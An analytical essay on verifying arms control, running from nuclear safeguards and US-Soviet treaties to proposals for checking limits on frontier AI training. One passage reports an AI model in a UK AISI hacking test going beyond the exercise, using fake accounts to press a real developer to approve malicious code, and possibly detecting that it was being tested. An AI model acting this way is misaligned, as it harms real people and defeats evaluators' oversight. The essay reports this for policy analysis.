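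Long-range missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 they used similar boosters and launch pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to missile limits that did not require inspections.

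Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category. Any sign that a system is military would be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and similar systems would be running throughout the army and the economy. They suggest agreements on behaviour instead, because others can observe its effects, although nobody could respond to a violation until after it had caused damage.

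This forecast rests more on the theory than on the data. The 29 cases leave out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, and components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so much of it would probably not have qualified under their own criteria. Their forecast is also about limits on military uses of AI. A limit on all very large training runs would not require anyone to tell a military run from a civilian one.

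### Why a country with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though limits would save both sides money and inspections can expose cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to what they call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

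In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps to the deal if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in any one round, τ the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded, S the benefit of the deal that a cheat would lose, G the gain from arming successfully, and k the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.1, k is a tenth of S, and success is worth six times S. Monitoring then has to catch at least 44 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts. If success is worth eight times S, it has to catch 67 per cent. A country that expects AI to give its owner a decisive advantage would therefore want very close monitoring.

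There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a deal can allow, because the more the monitors learn, the more their government gains from breaking the deal and using the knowledge in a war or an arms race. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is still safe for the country that accepts it. The model implies that if monitoring gave away nothing useful, rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

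Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide from spies. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspectors, but Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

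By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden weapons work. That office also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the explanation that Iraq was protecting him, though Iraq's earlier concealment had given the Americans good reason to be suspicious.

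Better inspection methods can make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. A sensor at one Soviet factory could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors also used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

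The trade-off is easier to see after the fact than to measure in advance. Coe and Vaynman say that missile talks failed in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s because satellites had improved. In a later paper, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the success mostly to changes in the rockets. Both explanations could be right, since satellites can only count missiles that look different from space launchers, but the case would then be weaker evidence for either theory alone.

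A country can let inspectors into its civilian nuclear plants fairly safely, because the plants reveal little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but raised no wider military fears. The 2015 agreement with Iran likewise provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but much less access to military bases.

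### Enrichment as a dividing line

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a sharp distinction between civilian and military nuclear programmes that AI lacks. They argue that a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and that neither activity has a peaceful purpose. This last claim is too strong, since France extracts plutonium from used fuel commercially and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. Vaynman and Volpe conclude nearly the opposite, because the same plant can serve civilian or military purposes.

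The two views are compatible if inspectors tell permitted from forbidden use by examining the material rather than the plant. Nobody can tell from outside what a centrifuge hall is making, but an inspector who gets a sample of the uranium can measure its enrichment.

The table shows the 22.5 kg of uranium-235 from the earlier example at four levels of enrichment. The last column assumes a plant that could make this much weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in a year, and ignores losses and the time needed to rearrange the machines.

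| Enrichment | Typical use | Total uranium | Share of work already done | Time left to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Power reactors | 643 kg | 58% | 5 months |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 113 kg | 89% | 39 days |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 37.5 kg | 97% | 9 days |
| 90% | Weapons, some submarine reactors | 25 kg | 100% | None |

The main legal line is 20 per cent enrichment, where *22 U.S.C. § 6324* (2017) begins its definition of highly enriched uranium. The glossary of Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, classes such uranium as material that someone could use in an explosive without enriching it further. The IAEA uses the same line, setting its significant quantity at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for uranium below 20 per cent.

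The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so crossing 20 per cent is not in itself illegal, and Iran could enrich to 60 per cent and still describe the work as peaceful. A state can also do most of the enrichment needed for a bomb without crossing 20 per cent, since uranium at that level has already had 89 per cent of it. Other governments therefore worry a great deal about a stock of such uranium, even though 20 per cent sounds low.

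The level to which a government has enriched uranium doesn't show what it intends to do with it. But two laboratories can measure the same sample and get the same answer, and uranium enriched to 90 per cent is as useful in a bomb now as it was in 1945. Governments that disagree about how much a level matters can therefore still agree on the measurement.

### The general-purpose argument

Many critics of nuclear-style controls start by pointing out that AI is not a weapon. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. They add that AI, unlike the bomb, becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so there is no obvious point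 at which a country "has" it.

In a Chatham House comment, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can measure. They think methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is general-purpose software. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a model that helps chemists find new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, with no separate "mode" for either use.

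All three pieces suggest other precedents. Horowitz and Kahn, like Afina and Lewis, recommend something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on behaviour, such as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how closely ships could operate and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. Patel compares AI with industrialisation and so similarly prefers to ban particular harmful uses.

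These are good arguments against controlling AI in general, but few people propose that. OpenAI's plan for an inspectorate exempted everything below a threshold. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and governments license nuclear power stations without licensing household appliances.

Ordinary use of AI takes far less computation than frontier development. Suppose someone gets a million tokens a day from a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, that comes to 10^17 operations a day. The user would take about 270,000 years to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties. A limit on training at that level would apply to a few dozen companies at most and to no individual user.

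The critics partly accept this. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can require supercomputers, and Klyman and Piliero say that governments can control who has the computing power to build the most advanced models. Their objection is mainly about what happens once a model exists and people can copy it.

A limit on large-scale development would still harm civilians. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, that the interwar powers could have tried. It would have been easy to check, because nobody would have had to tell army lorries from farm lorries, but the economy would have lost its lorries. A cap on all large training runs would take away less, since people could keep using existing models, but they would lose any benefits to medicine or science from the models that were never trained.

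Horowitz and Kahn reply more convincingly that if open-weight models a few months behind the frontier are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controls on frontier models won't prevent those uses. This objection is hard to answer for cyberattacks, but it is much weaker against a rule meant to stop the first dangerous superintelligence.

### What could serve as AI's enrichment level

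Compute is the easiest candidate to measure, because it depends on the number of chips and how long they run. Unlike an enrichment level, a compute threshold becomes outdated, because developers need less computation each year to match a given model's performance. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have to supervise more and more developers, most of them harmless.

The right compute threshold also depends on a model's training data, since a small model that designs viruses may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on most models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

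A rule could instead restrict training and allow inference. This would let companies keep serving customers from very large data centres. But the later stages of training also involve a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts for software to score. Producing answers for distillation is also inference. Researchers are developing methods for classifying workloads, but even a perfect method would only separate training from inference. Someone who attacks a bank's computers with AI and someone whom the bank pays to look for weaknesses may run almost identical workloads.

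Measured capability is closest to what people fear. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then someone may have copied it. The results are also reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

A test by the UK's AISI showed how hard it is to tell permitted from forbidden use of AI. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and some safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training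 may have improved the models, or they may have detected the test.

Behaviour that appears in a fifth of runs is easy to find, but if a model did something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs would miss it about 96 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without the behaviour to be 95 per cent confident that its true rate was below one in 1,000. If the model behaved differently outside tests, no number of test runs would establish its rate in actual use.

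The neutron detectors of the 1980s gave inspectors a physical measurement that experts on both sides could check. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to read a model's tendencies directly from its weights, but their methods don't yet give results that the whole field would accept.

### What outside evaluators could establish about Anthropic's models

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, has come closer than most outsiders to inspecting a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

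Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their guess mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, rather than on the company's safeguards or training, and that basis weakens as models become more capable.

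Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's evidence without looking for their own. A proper inspection might establish more. But Anthropic had full access to its models, and its report still lists hidden abilities and undetected awareness of tests among the things the company might have underestimated.

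METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI will take over AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With uranium, inspectors can measure a sample to determine whether it is enriched above 20 per cent.

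The problem seems to be partly scientific. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies therefore make few claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Even with its extra access, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

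Secrecy caused a separate problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is close to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, except that the secrets are commercial as well as military. Evidence of how quickly a company's AI is improving its successors may also show competitors how to do the same.

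Coe and Vaynman suggest, as one remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a country is complying. METR already does something like this. It was free to publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so competing companies will evidently let the same outsiders in. But these are American companies that voluntarily agreed to terms with an American group. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on METR's word. The United States would worry that an international team might pass what it learned to Beijing, much as Iraq worried that inspectors would pass information to the CIA.

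## How nuclear limits are checked

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control atomic energy. The committee, which included Groves and Bush, gave the problem to five consultants, including Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the group. Their study, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded that inspectors alone could not control atomic energy.

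### Ownership instead of inspection

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first tried to design an inspection system. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that a treaty against atomic weapons would give no security if it relied only on inspection. A country could keep its promise not to build bombs and still run the plants that make the material for them. Each country would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

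They also doubted that anyone could run such a system. A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Americans would probably resent such checks as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want a job looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for kinds of factory they had never heard of.

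The consultants proposed that an international authority should own or run the dangerous activities itself, from uranium mines to the plants that made fissile material. This would make inspection much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority's staff would stay expert by running plants and doing research. The plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that an authority that controlled uranium could control everything made from it.

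President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after he spoke, in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to check the ban later. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

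The American offer had a drawback for Moscow. Acheson's committee had left it to the US government to decide when to stop making bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to the authority while the United States still had a monopoly. Time's *Atomic Age* names Britain, Canada and the Netherlands as American allies that also found Baruch too rigid. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

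A more flexible American position would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

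### What a state agrees to under safeguards

Unlike the authority that the consultants wanted, the IAEA, founded in 1957, checks plants that states and companies own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, safeguards cover all of a member's nuclear material in peaceful use. The five members that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are exempt.

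Safeguards work roughly like this:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it.
2. The plant's operator measures what comes in and goes out, and regularly takes stock of what is there.
3. The IAEA fits seals and cameras, so that its inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened a container or moved material since their last visit.
4. Inspectors visit, compare the operator's books with their own measurements, and take samples for the laboratory.
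5. The IAEA reaches a conclusion about the state each year. If the state has broken its agreement, the agency's board of governors can report it to the Security Council.

The seals and cameras save inspectors a lot of work. Once they have measured a drum of uranium and sealed it, they only need to check the seal. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, inspectors have to measure the material again, and if some is missing, they may not be able to tell when it disappeared.

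The IAEA tries to detect the loss of one significant quantity before a state could turn it into a bomb. The IAEA (2025) aims to do this within one month for highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, which a state would first have to reprocess, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month may be too long for uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, since the plant in the earlier enrichment example could bring a bomb's worth of it to weapons grade in nine days.

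### Why the books never quite balance

For each period, accountants at a plant calculate the material unaccounted for:

M = B + I − O − E

where B is the material in the plant at the start, I what came in, O what went out (including waste) and E what is there at the end. If nobody took anything and every measurement was perfect, M would be zero. Real measurements have errors, particularly when the material is a liquid or powder moving through pipes and tanks, so M is almost never zero and may even be negative.

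Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to handle, and that the measurement error is 1 per cent. The uncertainty in M is

0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kg

which is ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is the standard deviation, the plant could lose much more than that without anyone being sure. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would have to set the alarm at about 132 kg. For a 95 per cent chance of setting it off, a thief would have to take about 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities.

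More frequent accounting makes a large, sudden loss easier to detect. If the operator calculates a balance every month, each one covers about 667 kg with an uncertainty of 6.7 kg, so inspectors would very likely notice a loss of 22 kg in one month. But if a state took 2 kg a month, each loss would be well within the uncertainty, and after a year the state would have 24 kg, enough for three bombs. Inspectors could add up the monthly figures to look for a pattern of losses, but a badly calibrated instrument would produce a similar pattern.

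At plants like this, the IAEA therefore relies heavily on cameras, seals and instruments in the pipework, which can show that nobody has taken material out of the building by an unexpected route. Most sites are much easier to check. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them.

### Wider access after Iraq

Even perfect accounts can't reveal material that a state never declared, such as the uranium in Iraq's secret programme. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete. Checking completeness is much harder, because inspectors have to look for things that may not exist in places nobody has listed.

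In 1997 the IAEA's board responded to the Iraqi case with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors get multiple-entry visas and access to more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. But to visit a site they need a reason connected with the state's declarations, and the state can limit what they see to protect secrets.

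The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. According to the IAEA, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force in June 2025. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an older type of agreement that suspends both the requirement to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency admits that this seriously weakens its conclusions about them.

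The IAEA does all this with few people. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts its staff at about 2,500, including 350 inspectors, and its budget at €384 million. That budget also pays for other work, such as reactor safety and cancer treatment. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Its work had covered more than 1,300 sites the year before, so an average site gets only two or three field verifications a year.

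The 1946 consultants thought that one diffusion plant would need almost as many inspectors as the IAEA now has for the whole world. They assumed that inspectors would watch people, whereas the IAEA mostly monitors material and now uses cameras for much of that work. The consultants also wanted a system strong enough for the United States to give up its own bombs, which is more assurance than the IAEA has ever had to provide.

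The agency has trouble collecting even this modest budget. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of it, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without large payments soon, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

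### Why nuclear powers counted missiles

The IAEA's inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons don't acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, used their own inspectors to check each other's arsenals under separate treaties. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) looked at 33 arms control treaties and found that countries in two-party treaties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time.

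Most of the inspection counts in the table come from Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*.

| Treaty | In force | Main limit | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | From 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT I | From 1972 | No new launchers for long-range land-based missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
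| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | About 850 inspections, ending in 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads | More than 1,100 inspections |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads | 328 inspections, ending in 2020 |

The early treaties limited only what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Negotiators first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They left underground tests legal and banned the rest, which sensors could detect from a distance.

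The INF treaty was the first to send large numbers of inspectors into the other side's bases. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other country watched. For 13 years, about thirty Americans also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Americans had an X-ray machine large enough to scan a missile in its container.

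START I added a 74-page protocol on inspections alone. One clause covered missiles carried by lorry, which satellites can lose track of. On request, a country had to open the roofs of the missiles' shelters and leave the launchers in the open or halfway out of the door so that the other side's satellites could count them.

None of these treaties tracked individual warheads in storage. Countries guard warhead designs closely, partly because the details could help others build a bomb or work out how to disable one. Mayhew and colleagues give a second reason, which is that negotiators mainly feared a surprise attack, and a stored warhead can't be used in one until someone mounts it on a missile. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads regardless of how many it carried, while New START counted the actual number. Inspectors could pick a missile and look at its front end,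 where covers hid the warheads' shape but not their number.

A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would need a way for inspectors to tell real warheads from fakes without learning how the real ones work.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

One method is to measure a few agreed properties and hide everything else. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container, and a device called an information barrier turned the result into a yes or no. Inspectors could learn, for example, that the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

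The three parties never put the system into use. Political interest faded, and they had not settled how to prove that the equipment could be trusted. The warhead's owner may suspect that a detector supplied by the inspectors records secrets, while the inspectors may suspect that one supplied by the owner is rigged to pass every item. A plain lump of plutonium in the container would also pass the test, so the owner could cheat by presenting one in place of a warhead.

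The other approach compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording anything secret. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a set of detectors that count how many get through. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings the total to a number N that both sides know. If T is the count that a genuine warhead would add and W the count that the tested object adds, the detector ends at

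(N − T) + W

Suppose N is 5,000 and T is 1,800, so the owner loads the detector with 3,200. A genuine warhead adds about 1,800, which brings the reading to about 5,000. Every other detector also shows about 5,000, so the inspectors learn only that the object matches. A fake that lets 2,400 neutrons through would give 5,600. To stop the owner from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which to use on the object under test.

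Researchers have shown that this works with metal cubes, but no treaty has used it on a bomb. Proving that a building contains no warheads is simpler, because there is no design to protect. In 2023 the UN's disarmament research institute and the Swiss army rehearsed that kind of inspection at a disused military site in Menzingen, using radiation detectors that stored no data.

### South Africa and North Korea

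South Africa is the best example of a country proving it had disarmed. It took its bombs apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and told the world about them in 1993. The IAEA therefore had to confirm that the bombs were gone and that the country had declared all the uranium from them. South Africa offered inspectors access anywhere at any time, and they reconstructed the programme's history from plant records, interviews and their own measurements.

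The inspectors found no sign that anything was missing. This fell just short of proof, because an enrichment plant's accounts contain errors, as a reprocessing plant's do, and the government had destroyed many of its documents on the weapons. But South Africa wanted other countries to believe that nothing was missing, so inspectors could ask about anything that looked odd and expect an answer.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium, all of it on one occasion in 1990. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out when a sample was last purified. The IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times over about three years. When the agency asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold waste from the extraction, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving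 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within about a year of their first visit, but governments found it harder to decide how to respond. The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the treaty, and in a 1994 deal that lasted eight years, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let the IAEA monitor them. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003, as members may do with three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006, the year the Security Council first imposed sanctions.

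The freeze suggests that detection was useful even without a strong response. Detection gave other governments time to negotiate, and North Korea made no plutonium at the monitored plants for eight years. But no government was willing to use enough force or offer enough in return to stop North Korea once it had decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Before June 2025 the IAEA knew a good deal about Iran's declared uranium, and estimated that 440.9 kg of it was enriched to as much as 60 per cent (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency had also concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but could not say whether the material from that programme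 was still hidden.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attacks, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, according to an IAEA report (2026).

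Inspectors returned to most of the undamaged sites that autumn, under an agreement that Grossi signed in Cairo, but Iran never reported what had happened to the material at the bombed ones. In February 2026 fighting again stopped all the agency's fieldwork. By June it had managed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, and Grossi told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the damaged sites (IAEA (2026)). Iran and the United States reached an interim accord that month. Grossi said it gave his inspectors access, but an Iranian minister said there were no plans to let them in.

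Iran had still not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites on 19 November 2026, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Under its own standard, the agency should check Iran's highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not done so for more than 17 months.

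Iran argues that normal inspections can't take place while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The danger is real enough that the IAEA withdrew its staff. But the danger is a weaker reason for refusing to say where the uranium is, although Iran has an obvious motive to keep the location secret after just losing its enrichment plants to bombs.

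Until June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium and report that it was growing, but governments disagreed about how to respond. Inspectors have been unable to measure the stock since the strikes that month. The strikes made it harder for Iran to enrich more uranium, but they also deprived other governments of their best information about the uranium it already had.

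Baruch wanted penalties that no great power could veto. Iran, a rare test of the idea, shows that removing the veto makes a penalty easier to impose, but other countries still have to enforce it. The 2015 nuclear deal let any of its main parties restore UN sanctions without a new vote that Russia or China could block. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In June 2026 the IAEA's board again demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026).

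### The end of New START

The treaties between the nuclear powers have mostly ended for reasons other than a failure to detect cheating. For years, the United States accused Russia of testing and then deploying a cruise missile that the INF treaty banned. American intelligence had spotted the missile even though inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

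Mayhew and colleagues think the two governments should have made more use of the treaty's private commission, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. Private talks might have cleared up a misunderstanding, but if the American account is right, Russia knowingly broke the treaty because it wanted the missile more.

The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed replacement. Satellite images can still be used to count silos, submarines and bombers, but they don't show how many warheads are on each missile, and many American and Russian missiles have room for more than they carried under the treaty.

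## How limits on AI could be checked

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspections for decades before either let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases. No government has signed a treaty that caps AI development, but researchers are already working out how inspectors could check compliance with one.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that limits on AI could be checked. He looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and test bans, and found that the strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failures. He argued that, with preparation, governments could reduce the main obstacles to checking AI (secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent) to a size that nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips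 without exposing anyone's data, and they would need to start a small, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once they wanted to.

Baker found only a few serious attempts to cheat under the strongest nuclear verification systems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because his count cannot include undiscovered violations. His advice to start small has better support, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

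Since 2023, researchers have made some progress on verification methods, producing several long studies and the first pilot equipment. Governments have hardly begun work on an inspection system, and no public agreement lets one country inspect another's AI data centres.

### Safeguards applied to chips

Most proposals borrow the structure of IAEA safeguards, and each borrowed part fits imperfectly.

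| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | AI chips | The same chip can do permitted and forbidden work |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Better methods keep lowering the amount that matters |
| Time to turn material into a bomb | Length of a training run | A large site can finish in days |
| Measuring enrichment | Checking what chips compute | A finished computation leaves no sample to test |

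Chips are easier to count than plutonium left in a plant's pipes. But a full count doesn't show what the chips have been used for, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of jobs and inspectors check it. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

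If inspectors can account for a share a of a site's work, the unexplained part is

U = (1 − a) × n × r × t

where n is the number of chips, r the useful operations each performs per second and t the time. Take 100,000 H100s over 30 days, with 98 per cent of the work accounted for. Then U is about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. A reprocessing plant has the same difficulty, since a small percentage of a very large flow can still be dangerous. To keep the unexplained work below 10^24 for a whole year, inspectors would have to account for 99.92 per cent of it.

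Inspectors would also have to work faster than the IAEA, which aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. A site with 30,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in under ten days and 10^24 in less than a day. Monthly visits could therefore easily come too late, so inspectors would need a continuous record.

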